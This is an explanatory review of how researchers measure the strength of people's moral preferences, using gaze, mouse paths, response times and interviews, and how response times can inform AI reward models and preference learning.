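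It is safer to draw conclusions from what people didn't look at. A participant who never looked at the line about the child probably didn't weigh the child, so a fitted weight near zero would show only that they missed the line. Civai, Capraro and Polonio similarly found, in a study of how people respond to injustice, that people who focused on the offender's payoff and punishment changed their behaviour when they saw the victim's payoff.

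### Mouse paths

In a typical mouse-tracking experiment, a person clicks a "start" button at the bottom centre of the screen and moves the cursor to one of two answers in the upper corners. The computer records the cursor's position about 100 times a second. If the path bends towards the answer they didn't choose, researchers take this as a sign that it was attractive too. They usually measure the path's average distance from a straight line, how often the cursor changes horizontal direction, and how often it crosses the midline between the answers, which suggests that the person changed their mind.

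Mouse paths can directly test one version of dual-process theory. If people who accept a personal harm, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, first feel an emotional objection and then override it, their cursor should start towards refusing and then turn towards accepting. Mouse tracking had already shown similar reversals in choices between gambles, where people who chose the riskier of two possible gains often moved towards the safer one first.

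A psychologist looked for the same reversals in two experiments with moral dilemmas. In the first, 91 students read dilemmas with the final proposed action hidden until they clicked "start". Mouse paths did not differ reliably between accepting and refusing the harm on any of the three measures, in personal or impersonal dilemmas. Paths were more curved and had more reversals in dilemmas that students later rated as difficult, so the method could detect some differences.

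The second experiment, with 96 students, used better-matched dilemmas and described both courses of action, so nobody had to answer "yes" or "no". This time students reversed more often on the way to refusing the harm, the opposite of the prediction. That result mostly disappeared without a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone accepted the harm, so it is probably weak evidence about refusals in general.

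These results are evidence against the idea that people usually start moving towards refusal and then correct themselves, but they don't rule out a correction before the hand moves. Students had read most of the story before they clicked, so some could have guessed the proposed action and settled the conflict by then. The results are also compatible with emotion and reasoning working at the same time.

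Mouse paths can contain information that total response time doesn't. In *Conflict in moral and nonmoral decision making*, Gautheron, Quinton and Smeding (2024) asked 42 students whether they would do various things, such as vandalizing a park or writing an email, if it meant gaining or losing €1 or €100. Students answered by moving a cursor along a scale from "not at all" to "absolutely". Moral and nonmoral decisions took about equally long, but the cursor moved clearly away from the centre about 35% of the way through a moral decision, compared with 55% for a nonmoral one. Money also changed the moral answers less.

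When €100 and a nonmoral action favoured different answers, the cursor moved first towards the answer that suited the action, then crossed towards the other. This suggests that students considered the action before the money, although Gautheron and colleagues note that it could also reflect a habit of drifting towards the answer "absolutely". An ordinary curved path would not have shown which consideration was influencing the movement, but the researchers could suggest an answer because they had varied the action and the money separately.

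Recording mouse movements can also change them. To keep students moving, Gautheron and colleagues made the slider shrink whenever the mouse stopped. Many students responded by wiggling the mouse to gain time, and the team had to discard 35% of the trials from its analysis of the paths.

### Asking people how sure they are

A confidence rating takes a few seconds per question and needs no equipment. The difficulty ratings in the first mouse-tracking experiment matched the curvature of the paths, so people seem to have some insight into which choices were hard for them. In Pärnamets and colleagues' third experiment, people could answer before the computer prompted them. When they did, they rated their confidence 0.37 points higher on a seven-point scale, which fits the idea that strong preferences produce quick answers.

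Across participants, confidence and speed were not reliably related in any of the three experiments. This isn't strong evidence against a link, since each experiment had about 20 people and the researchers measured only the time from the prompt to the click. The selection problem could also have affected the confidence ratings. Falandays and Spivey's students were about a quarter of a point more confident when they chose the target, but only when the analysis excluded the time-outs.

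Stated confidence can differ from preference strength. Someone may be sure that two patients have equal claims, pick one arbitrarily, and report high confidence. Another person may strongly favour a patient who is a parent but doubt whether parenthood should count. Asking "How much better is this option?" measures preference strength more clearly than asking "How sure are you?", and some developers ask annotators to grade their preferences this way. People also use scales differently, so a 5 from one person may mean the same as a 7 from another. This makes ratings more useful for comparing one person's answers with each other than for comparing people.

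### Letting people decline to choose

A forced choice hides indecision, because a person who cannot decide still has to choose someone. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh et al., 2021) studied choices about who should receive an organ and allowed participants to express indecision. It argues that people can be indecisive for different reasons, and it gives a separate mathematical model for each of several possible explanations.

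In one simple model, a person declines to choose whenever the two patients' scores are too close. If the weights are 0.10 per life year and 0.5 per child, someone who needs a difference of at least 0.3 would decline whenever the first patient gains between two and eight more years than the parent. But a person might decline because both patients have such strong claims that rejecting either feels wrong, even if one scores well above the other. Others may think they lack the information to decide, or that nobody should make such a choice.

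As with people who may have no view, it helps to make one patient slightly better off and ask again. Anyone who thought the patients exactly equal should choose once one of them gains another year of life. Someone who still declines may be torn between claims they find hard to compare, or may think the difference is too small to act on. Increasing the gain further would help distinguish these explanations.

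Some people will decline just to avoid the effort. Researchers can look for this by including pairs in which one patient is better on every feature.

### Interviews about kidney decisions

Every measure so far depends on the features the researcher put in the survey. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues instead interviewed twenty people about who should receive a kidney and why. Participants valued patients' attributes to different degrees and used rules of thumb to simplify the decision. Some changed their opinions, and some lacked confidence, for example because they wanted information they didn't have.

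A weighted sum can miss such rules. Someone might care whether a patient has any dependent children but not how many. If most patients in the survey had one child or none, the model might fit this person well by counting each child as equal to five years of life. It would then predict that three children offset fifteen years, when for this person they offset only five. Asking the person in an interview whether the number of children matters would reveal the mistake.

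People's explanations have limits too. No participant in the study by Pärnamets and colleagues noticed that their gaze controlled the timing of the prompts, so if the timing changed some of their answers, they could not have mentioned it as a cause. People may also describe the rule they think they ought to follow instead of the one they used. Twenty interviews can show that some people reason in a particular way, but not how common that reasoning is.

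### Cost and practicality

| Measure | Cost and intrusion | Use outside the laboratory | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Special equipment, calibration for each person, a camera on the face | Difficult | Which information the person looked at, if each item has its own place |
| Mouse path | Software only, but people may have to keep moving | Possible on a computer with a mouse | Competition between answers, and sometimes which consideration came first |
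| Confidence or difficulty rating | A few seconds per question | Easy | That a choice was hard |
| Option to decline | One more button | Easy | That the person wouldn't choose, but not why |
| Interview | A lot of staff time, and people must explain themselves to a stranger | Possible with small groups | Reasons and rules, as the person describes them |

Eye tracking may become easier to use. Falandays and colleagues point out that software can now follow a person's eyes through a phone's camera. In a kidney survey, the camera would need to be accurate enough to show whether someone is looking at the line about children or the line about life years, and participants would have to agree to turn it on. A simpler substitute is to cover each piece of information and record which ones people uncover. This works in an ordinary web browser, but the extra effort may lead people to look at less information.

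A few interviews are probably the best place for a team to start finding out which values people weigh. The people interviewed can mention a consideration that the survey left out, such as whether a patient has already had a transplant, and the team can add it before collecting thousands of choices.

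## What else changes these signals, and what can be done about it?

Even when a survey covers the right considerations, people's answers and response times depend on more than their values. Konovalov and Krajbich list decision strategy, movement speed, complexity, stakes and the number of questions already answered among the influences on response times. These are confounds when an analyst could mistake their effects for differences in preference strength.

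| Factor | How it moves the signal | False conclusion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal speed | Some people read, decide and click faster on every question | Fast people have stronger preferences | Compare each person's times only with their own |
| Text length and complexity | Long or difficult descriptions take longer to read | People care less about whatever the long questions describe | Match the lengths, or time the reading separately |
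| Practice | People speed up as they learn the layout | Preferences strengthen during the survey | Practice questions and a random question order |
| Fatigue | Tired people slow down, or stop reading and speed up | Preferences weaken, or strengthen | Short sessions, with easy check questions throughout |
| Time limits | People decide on less evidence, and their slowest answers go missing | Preferences are strong | A generous limit or none, and a count of missed answers |
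| Stakes | People think longer when more depends on the answer | Preferences about grave matters are weak | Compare questions with similar stakes |
| Language | A second language slows reading and can change the choice | Non-native speakers have weaker preferences or other values | Offer people their first language |
| Age | Older people tend to answer more slowly, partly out of caution | Older people care less | Estimate speed and caution for each person |
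| Device delay | Screens, keyboards and networks add time | People with slow devices are hesitating | Time answers on the device itself, and keep to one device |
| Inattention | Skipping the text gives fast answers, and interruptions give slow ones | Careless people have firm views, and interrupted people are torn | Ask what the text said, and log when people leave the page |
| Trimming of extreme times | The analyst removes real hesitation along with interruptions | Few choices were close | Set the rule in advance, and report results with and without it |

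### Comparing people with themselves

Suppose annotator X answers two questions in 3 and 5 seconds, and annotator Y answers the same two in 8 and 12. An analyst who pools the four times and treats faster answers as stronger preferences would rank X's weaker preference (5 seconds) above Y's stronger one (8 seconds). But Y may just read slowly. If reading and clicking take X 2 seconds and Y 7, then X spent 1 and 3 seconds deciding, while Y spent 1 and 5. Y therefore spent less time deciding on the stronger preference (1 second) than X did on the weaker one (3 seconds).

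Ranking the times within each person removes this error, because it compares Y's 8 seconds only with Y's 12. But the analyst no longer learns who feels more strongly. If Y were close to indifferent on both questions, the analyst couldn't tell that from a ranking of Y's times.

Comparing one person's response times with each other does provide information. Konovalov and Krajbich split each person's choices into a faster and a slower half, and checked how many in each half fitted the preferences estimated from that person's choices. For gambles, 89% of the faster choices fitted and 80% of the slower ones. For choices between earlier and later payments, the figures were 79% and 71%.

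Ranking each person's response times doesn't help if that person's questions differ in length. Suppose annotator Z reads four words a second. One question has 40 words, and Z takes 4 seconds to decide after reading it. Another has 160 words, but Z finds it easy and decides in 1 second. The response times are 14 and 41 seconds, so the ranking treats Z's stronger preference as the weaker one.

Subtracting the reading time (10 and 40 seconds) restores the right order, but only if the estimate of Z's reading speed is accurate. If Z reads 10% more slowly than the analyst thinks, the leftover times are about 5.1 and 5.4 seconds, and the order is wrong again. It is safer to write questions of similar length, or to let people read the case before the clock starts. If they read first, though, some people will make up their minds while reading, and the measured time will leave out part of their decision.

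Differences between questions can affect response times more than differences between people do. In *When I Choose for You*, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska asked 20 people to resolve 42 moral dilemmas on behalf of someone sitting next to them. People read each dilemma at their own pace, and the two possible answers appeared a few seconds after they pressed a key. After allowing for the type of dilemma and the answer given, the team estimated that differences between people accounted for about 10% of the remaining variation in response times (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between individual dilemmas for about 18%. The sample is small and the results are preliminary, and people may have answered some dilemmas slowly because most of them found the two answers close. But ranking response times within each person would have removed only the 10% due to differences between people.

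Practice is a particular problem in surveys that choose each question based on earlier answers. The questions get closer to a person's indifference point and therefore harder, which should slow people down, but practice speeds them up. One of Konovalov and Krajbich's gambling experiments worked this way, and they left it out when they estimated preferences from response times alone.

Device delays are small, but they can be large relative to the differences researchers look for. A delay of 0.1 seconds is more than half of the 0.19-second difference between reversed and repeated choices in the delay task. A constant delay cancels out when researchers compare one person's response times, but not if the person uses a phone for one session and a laptop for the next.

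Trimming slow answers can remove the most useful ones. Suppose an analyst using the drift-diffusion model, with a boundary of 1, drops every decision time above 2 to exclude people who got distracted. This removes far more answers from an indifferent person than from someone with a drift rate of 2. The indifferent person's average falls from 1.00 to 0.78 while the other person's stays at 0.48, so the difference between them shrinks by more than 40%. Deadlines have a similar effect. People in the delay task missed the deadline on 2.6% of the questions, which were probably among their closest choices.

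### Wording, order and the wish to look good

The wording of a moral question can change people's choices as well as how long they take to choose. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. This shift of 2.2 in log odds is as large as the effect of 22 extra years of life for someone with a weight of 0.10 per life year.

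Most framing effects are smaller. Across 146 experiments on moral judgments, describing outcomes as gains instead of losses changed people's answers by about 0.50 standard deviations on average. Correcting for unpublished results lowers the estimate to 0.22, or roughly 0.4 in log odds. At the same weight, that still equals the effect of four life years. A kidney survey could therefore give different exchange rates depending on whether it describes years gained or years lost.

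Psychologists have also found that people accept a sacrifice more often, and decide faster, when the text fully describes the action and its consequences than when it gives only part of that information. When details are missing, a slow answer may reflect the effort of filling them in.

Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. People are less willing to divert a trolley if they have just considered pushing someone off a footbridge, but the order affects their answers about pushing less. Researchers can cancel this effect in a group's average by randomizing the order, but not in an individual's answers, because each person sees the questions in only one order.

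People may also change their answer to a repeated question because of how they answered it the first time. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided twice whether to let two people receive real, painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. About a third switched the second time, mainly to share the harm more evenly. They would look inconsistent on the usual measure of response stability, although many were following a principle of fairness. Someone answering a kidney survey might likewise favour a parent in one question and a childless patient in the next to be fair overall. Researchers can reduce this by telling people to treat each pair of patients as a separate case, and can ask some of those who switch why they did.

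People may also answer to make a good impression. Those who refuse to sacrifice someone tend to seem more trustworthy, so people have a reason to refuse in a survey even if they would accept the sacrifice in private. Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets reported in 2017 that people conformed to a majority that rejected sacrifices, but not to one that accepted them. To measure this pressure, researchers could tell a random half of participants that others will see their answers, then compare the two halves.

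### Imagined choices and real ones

Most moral surveys ask people to imagine consequences that will never happen. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, tested how much this matters when doing the right thing costs money. They gave 20 people £20 each and told them that a stranger would receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. They could keep whatever was left, multiplied by a random number up to 10. Participants had met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock. They then watched a recording of the stranger's hand, which they believed was live video.

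These participants kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who read a short description and imagined the choice, said they would keep £1.53. The difference is about two standard deviations. Of 88 people the team surveyed, 74% had predicted that people would keep less when the money and shocks were real.

However, the two groups also answered different questions. In the written version, people said whether they would keep the money or spend it to stop the shocks, while in the real version they could compromise in each of 20 rounds. The published average and standard deviation for the written version are what you would get if two people kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. Someone inclined to split the money may have had no way to say so.

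FeldmanHall and colleagues then gave three more groups increasingly detailed imaginary versions. One group read a longer description, another went through the 20 rounds on a computer, and a third also met the stranger and felt the sample shock. People kept more money at each step. The 15 people in the most detailed version kept about as much as those with real money, although with groups this small the true averages could easily differ by £3. So much of the original gap seems to come from how the researchers presented the choice. The sample shock may also have reassured people, since those in the real version rated it only 3.25 out of 10 for pain.

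The team found no link between how closely people felt watched and how much money they kept. But only 15 people answered the question about feeling watched, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

Someone who answers a kidney survey has no money to gain, so an experiment with mice is a closer comparison. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. A painful shock would go to the five mice after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Sixteen per cent of the students let the timer run out. Of 83 students who only imagined the situation, 34% said they wouldn't press the button.

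Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge imaginary dilemmas through inexperience, or may use their answers to signal virtue. But an experimenter stayed in the room during the real version, so students had reason to care about appearances there too. Many also doubted the set-up, and on average they were 55% sure that no shocks would follow. The results didn't change when the team excluded the 12 who were completely sure, and most students reported feeling very uncomfortable.

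The students had also rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten ordinary trolley-style dilemmas. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of shocking the single imaginary mouse by 2.14. For the real choice, the figure was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting what people do.

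Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. My rough calculation from the published figures puts the odds ratio for the imagined choice at 1.6 times the one for the real choice, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.6 to 4.3 times, a range that includes no difference.

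In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the experiment was too small to settle this. They add that the real version alone had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imaginary version. Timing may also have contributed to the difference between the versions. Students in the imaginary version made their choice about the mice straight after the ten dilemmas. Those in the real version waited one or two weeks, so any wish to be consistent with their earlier answers would have influenced them less.

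Other critics questioned the measure and the comparison with human dilemmas. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, subtracted each student's approval of refusing from their approval of sacrificing, and found a borderline link between this difference and the real choice. Bostyn and Roets object that this gives the same score to someone who finds both options appropriate and someone who finds neither appropriate. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that the experiment replaced human victims with mice, and that their team had already studied real trolley-like choices, including one where people's decisions changed how donated meals were shared among children. Bostyn and Roets reply that taking away a benefit is different from inflicting pain on a creature in the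 same room.

Among students who pressed the button, each extra point of approval for sacrifices in their earlier answers was associated with pressing about 1.4 seconds sooner. Those who approved more also reported less doubt. This fits the idea that a stronger preference leads to a faster choice, even when the consequences seem real. But the experiment couldn't measure response times for students who refused, because refusing meant doing nothing.

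Newer experiments suggest that hypothetical answers have some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted whom people shocked. Participants had given those answers two weeks earlier, according to Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four to five years before and had them choose which strangers would lose a $1 bonus. Their old answers predicted some of the new choices, including whether they always destroyed as few bonuses as possible. However, the stakes were low, and there was little variation to predict because 87% of people minimized the loss in every dilemma with bonuses on both tracks.

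Researchers can use a survey about hypothetical choices to learn something about who is more willing to accept a sacrifice, even if its estimate of how many people would accept one is wrong.

### A design for a moral survey

A researcher could handle many of these problems in a kidney survey with 60 questions in each of three sessions, using perhaps half an hour of each person's time.

1. **Practice.** Each session starts with a few questions that don't count. Konovalov and Krajbich used three before their gambling tasks.
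2. **Reading baseline.** People read ten pairs of descriptions, press a key when they have finished, and answer a factual question about a randomly chosen line. They don't choose between the patients. This shows how long each person takes to read and press a key on their own device.
3. **Random positions.** The software randomizes which patient is on the left, the order of the features and the order of the questions. Half the participants read about years gained and half about years lost. All descriptions have similar lengths.
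4. **Repeated and obvious questions.** Ten pairs appear twice in every session, so that the researcher can separate wavering within a session from lasting changes between sessions. Three other questions per session include a patient who is better on every feature, to catch inattention.
5. **Analysis within each person.** The researcher uses the baseline to predict the reading and key-pressing time *r* for each question, subtracts it from the response time *T*, and fits

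$$\log(T-r)=\text{person's average}+\beta\times\text{question number}+\text{remainder}$$

Here *β* captures practice and fatigue. A negative remainder means the person decided faster than they usually do at that stage of the survey. If *T* is smaller than *r*, the person probably skimmed the text. The researcher shouldn't also subtract each question's average time across people, because strong preferences may be the reason everyone answers a question quickly.

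6. **A test on held-out choices.** Before any analysis, the researcher sets aside 30 of the pairs that appear only once. One model learns from the other choices alone, and another from the same choices plus the remainders. A third uses the remainders after the researcher has shuffled them among each person's questions. The times are useful only if the second model predicts the held-out choices better than both of the others.

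Some confounds would remain. People may start deciding while they read, be more cautious about some moral questions than others, or lean towards one patient from the start. The design also gives no reliable way to compare preference strength between people.

The test on held-out choices can't detect a bias that affects every question in the survey. If people favour parents because it makes them look kind, they will also favour them in the held-out questions, and a model that has learned this bias will predict those answers well. The test also misses any gap between imagined and real choices. To find these errors, the researcher needs some choices with real consequences, such as how to divide an actual donation between two patient charities.

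## Do AI models learn priorities better from these signals?

Developers who train AI models on people's choices could also use response times to learn how strong each preference is. Most tests of this idea use simulated times, generated by a program that assumes strong preferences produce fast answers. These tests can show that a learning method works if the assumption holds, but researchers need times measured from real annotators to find out whether such times contain enough information to be useful.

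### Estimating one person's weights

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* describes a method for systems that learn someone's preferences by asking questions, such as an online shop or an assistive robot. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean signed choice divided by the mean decision time equals the drift rate divided by the boundary. The method uses this identity by asking each question several times, dividing the mean choice by the mean time for each one, and finding the weights that best explain the resulting ratios.

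Suppose a person with a boundary of 1 answers two kidney questions many times.

| Question | Mean signed choice | Mean decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient gains 20 more years | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| First patient gains 10 more years, second has a child | 0.245 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

In the first question, 20 years produce a ratio of 1.00, so each year has a weight of 0.05. In the second, ten years should produce 0.50, but the ratio is only 0.25, so the child has a weight of 0.25. One child therefore offsets five years. With many noisy questions the ratios won't fit together exactly, and the method uses ordinary least squares:

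$$\hat w=\Big(\sum_q n_q\,x_q x_q^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_q n_q\,x_q\,\frac{\text{mean signed choice on }q}{\text{mean decision time on }q}$$

Here *x_q* lists the differences between the two options on each feature, and *n_q* is the number of times the person answered question *q*. A computer can solve this in one step, while fitting a full drift-diffusion model takes much longer. The speed matters for a system that has to pick its next question while the person waits.

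The method assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features and that the person is equally cautious on every question. It also treats the non-decision time as known, although the paper reports that not knowing it made a negligible difference in its tests.

In theory, adding decision times to choices helps most when preferences are strong, because choices alone then provide almost no information (0.01 on the paper's scale for a boundary of 1 and a drift rate of 3). If every question is like that, choices and decision times together provide at least 0.33. But this lower bound depends on the question with the shortest mean decision time, so adding one very easy question lowers it for all the others.

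The system works with a fixed amount of the person's time, not a fixed number of questions. It asks questions in rounds, re-estimates the weights after each round and drops the options that look worst. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, it misidentified the person's favourite option less often when it used response times. No live participants answered its questions.

### Reward models that see each pair once

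Annotators who help train a language model often compare a given pair of answers only once, so there is no average choice or time for that pair. *Preference Learning with Response Time* gets round this by training a second model to predict how long each comparison takes on average. The simplest approach would then be to choose the score difference *r* for which *r* times the predicted time comes closest to the signed choice. Any error in the predicted time would carry over into *r*, though. The paper therefore proposes minimizing a different quantity:

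$$\big(Y-r\,\hat t-(T-\hat t\,)\,\tilde r\,\big)^2$$

*Y* is the signed choice, *T* is the actual decision time and *t̂* is the predicted decision time. Engineers can get *r̃*, a rough first estimate of the score difference, from an ordinary reward model trained on choices alone.

Suppose the true score difference is 2 and the boundary is 1, so the mean signed choice is 0.964 and the mean decision time is 0.482. The time model predicts 0.578, which is 20% too long. The simple approach then gives 0.964 ÷ 0.578, or 1.67. If the rough estimate is 1.8, the corrected approach gives

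$$\frac{0.964+(0.578-0.482)\times 1.8}{0.578}\approx 1.97$$

The remaining error of 0.03 is the product of two errors. The time model is off by a sixth of its prediction, and the rough estimate is off by 0.2. If either were exactly right, the remaining error would be zero. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

The method assumes that all annotators share one reward function, unless the features given to the model capture how they differ. The main analysis treats the boundary and non-decision time as known. For linear reward functions, the variance of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the variance of the method's estimate grows only linearly. The method beat choice-only training in tests that included comparisons of images. The paper calls these tests synthetic and semi-synthetic, so they can't show how well the method would work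 with real annotators' times.

### When annotators want different things

Suppose 40% of annotators strongly prefer answer A, with a drift rate of 3, and 60% mildly prefer answer B, with a drift rate of −1. Everyone has a boundary of 1 and compares the answers once.

| Annotators | Drift rate | Share choosing A | Mean signed choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 |
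| 60% | −1 | 11.9% | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| Everyone | 0.6 on average | 47% | −0.06 | 0.59 |

The average preference is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, in favour of A. But only 47% of choices go to A, so a reward model trained on these choices would score B higher. Dividing the pooled mean choice by the pooled mean time gives about −0.10, which also has the wrong sign, because this ratio averages people's drift rates, weighting each by how long the person takes to decide. The people who favour A care three times as much as the people who favour B, but they decide in less than half the time, so each counts for less than half as much.

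*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes converting each answer into a number before averaging. The number is positive for A and negative for B, and its size depends on the decision time. These are the sizes for a boundary of 1:

| Decision time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the number | 9 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

The size is almost exactly *a*/*t* − 1/*a* for quick answers, where *a* is the boundary and *t* the decision time, and falls towards zero for slow ones. The paper proves that the numbers from people with a given drift rate average to that drift rate. In the example, people who favour A average 3 and those who favour B average −1, so the overall average is 0.6. The method works even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once.

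The method also has to estimate the boundary, which it does from the fastest answers:

$$\hat a=-\frac{\log\big(\text{mean of }e^{-\lambda t}\big)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

When *λ* is large, only very quick answers contribute much to the mean. A higher boundary makes such answers rarer whatever people prefer, so their rarity can be used to estimate the boundary. The paper makes this estimate more accurate by comparing the results for *λ* and 4*λ*.

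The method is vulnerable to careless answers because it relies on quick ones. Someone who skips the text and clicks after 0.1 units counts as much as nine people who decide after 0.5. Careless clicks may cancel out if either answer is equally likely, but they would still make the boundary look lower than it is. Small errors in non-decision time matter too. If a true decision time of 0.2 is recorded as 0.3, the number assigned to the answer drops from 4 to 2.3.

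Differences in caution distort the result, because the method uses one boundary for everyone, close to that of the least cautious person. Suppose two people both have a drift rate of 1, but the first has a boundary of 1 and the second a boundary of 2. If the method uses a boundary of 1 for both, the first person's answers average 1, which is correct, but the second person's average only about 0.14. The two prefer A equally strongly, yet the method gives the more cautious person's preference about a seventh of the weight. If expert annotators think longer before answering, their views would count for less than those of hasty colleagues.

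In the paper's simulations, the choice-only estimate stopped improving as the data grew, while the new estimate kept getting closer to the true average. The paper also tests the method on measured response times from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The target was the average of the weights fitted to each person's own choices. Both methods estimated this average from random samples of the pooled answers, with no information about who gave which answer. On a scale where 1 means an identical ratio of weights, the new method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 answers, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small because the choice-only estimate was already close, but it might be larger on questions where a group is as divided as in the example above.

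### Learning a new person's preferences from a few choices

A model can also handle disagreement by adapting to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to read a few of someone's choices and predict the next one. The network doesn't need retraining for each new person, but it may do badly on people whose preferences are unlike any in its training data.

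Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can't adapt correctly to every new kind of person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The transformer multiplies each example's feature differences by the signed choice, averages the results and applies a fixed linear formula. Strong preferences all produce nearly the same choices, and no single linear formula can correct for this for everyone. Dividing the average signed choice by the average decision time solves the problem because the ratio is proportional to preference strength. However, the proof applies only to this design. With unlimited, varied choices that follow the standard model, ordinary logistic regression would recover a new person's weights without response times.

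The researchers tested the simplified transformer and GPT-2 on simulated data, then tested GPT-2 on response times measured from 42 people. These people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. The figures are the percentages of choices predicted correctly.

| Test | Familiar kinds of people: choices only | Familiar: with times | New kinds of people: choices only | New: with times |
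|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated times, simplified transformer | 93.6 | 87.8 | 78.3 | 89.1 |
| Simulated times, GPT-2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 69.4 | 87.5 |
| Measured times, 4 example choices | 60.6 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| Measured times, 8 example choices | 67.9 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Measured times, 16 example choices | 67.5 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

In the simulations, response times improved predictions a lot for new kinds of people but made them slightly worse for familiar kinds. With measured response times, the improvement for new people was smaller, but it grew with the number of examples, reaching 7.4 percentage points. This suggests that real response times can help a model adapt. However, each participant had first rated the foods from −10 to 10, and the model used those ratings to describe the options. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers don't usually provide such ratings. Sun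 and colleagues also warn that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

All these methods rely on exact formulas from the drift-diffusion model. ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, needs only the weaker assumption that when one annotator makes several similar comparisons, the faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method has five steps.

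1. Engineers group the comparisons so that the times within each group are comparable, for example by annotator.
2. They sort each group from fastest to slowest.
3. They add an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. The reward model scores both answers in every comparison. The strength of a preference is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.
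5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the rankings more probable.

The probabilities in step 5 come from the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. At each stage, a comparison's chance of coming next is *e* raised to its strength, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all remaining comparisons.

Suppose an annotator makes one comparison in four seconds and another in nine. If the reward model gives the faster one a strength of 2 and the slower one a strength of 1, the probability of the observed ranking is

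$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+1}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+1}\approx 0.49$$

If the strengths are swapped, the probability is 0.22, so training favours the first assignment. The Bradley–Terry model gives the annotator's two choices a probability of 0.64 under both assignments, so training it favours neither.

The model learns which answer the annotator preferred from the imaginary comparison. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, the comparison has negative strength and should rank below zero, which makes the observed ranking less likely. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so engineers can include comparisons with no recorded time.

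Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and response times. Each run used 50 training comparisons, split across five groups that differed in speed, as annotators might. The method did as well as choice-only training while using only 61 to 83% as much data. The table gives the percentage of new choices each method predicted correctly when trained on all the data.

| How the simulation produced choices and times | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked across groups | Shuffled times |
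|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, apart from the groups' speeds | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| Noisy choices and times | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 67.2 |

The gain was smallest, at 1.4 percentage points, when the drift-diffusion model produced the data, because its response times are the noisiest indicator of preference strength. Ignoring the groups' different speeds made predictions worse than using no times at all, and so did shuffling the times. An uninformative signal can therefore harm predictions, at least with so little training data.

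### The test with real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues then used measured response times from MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers. Each of the 10,461 pairs has four annotations, two of them from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. The researchers grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length, then ranked them by response time in sets of two. They turned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, into a reward model and repeated the experiment 30 times with different training and test data.

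The reward models trained on response times performed poorly, and Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that response time is not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

They also trained models with two other signals and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. Using each annotator's own statement of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points over choice-only training, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Since the same method worked with agreement, it probably failed with response times because of the times themselves, not because of the idea of learning from rankings.

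Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the other tasks in MultiPref may have made its response times less informative. Annotators chose an answer, compared the two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was, and justified it. The dataset records only the total time for all of this. Suppose an annotator needs four seconds to decide when the preference is strong and eight when it is weak, while the time for everything else varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. If that variation follows a bell curve, picking the comparison with the shorter total time would identify the stronger preference in only 54% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

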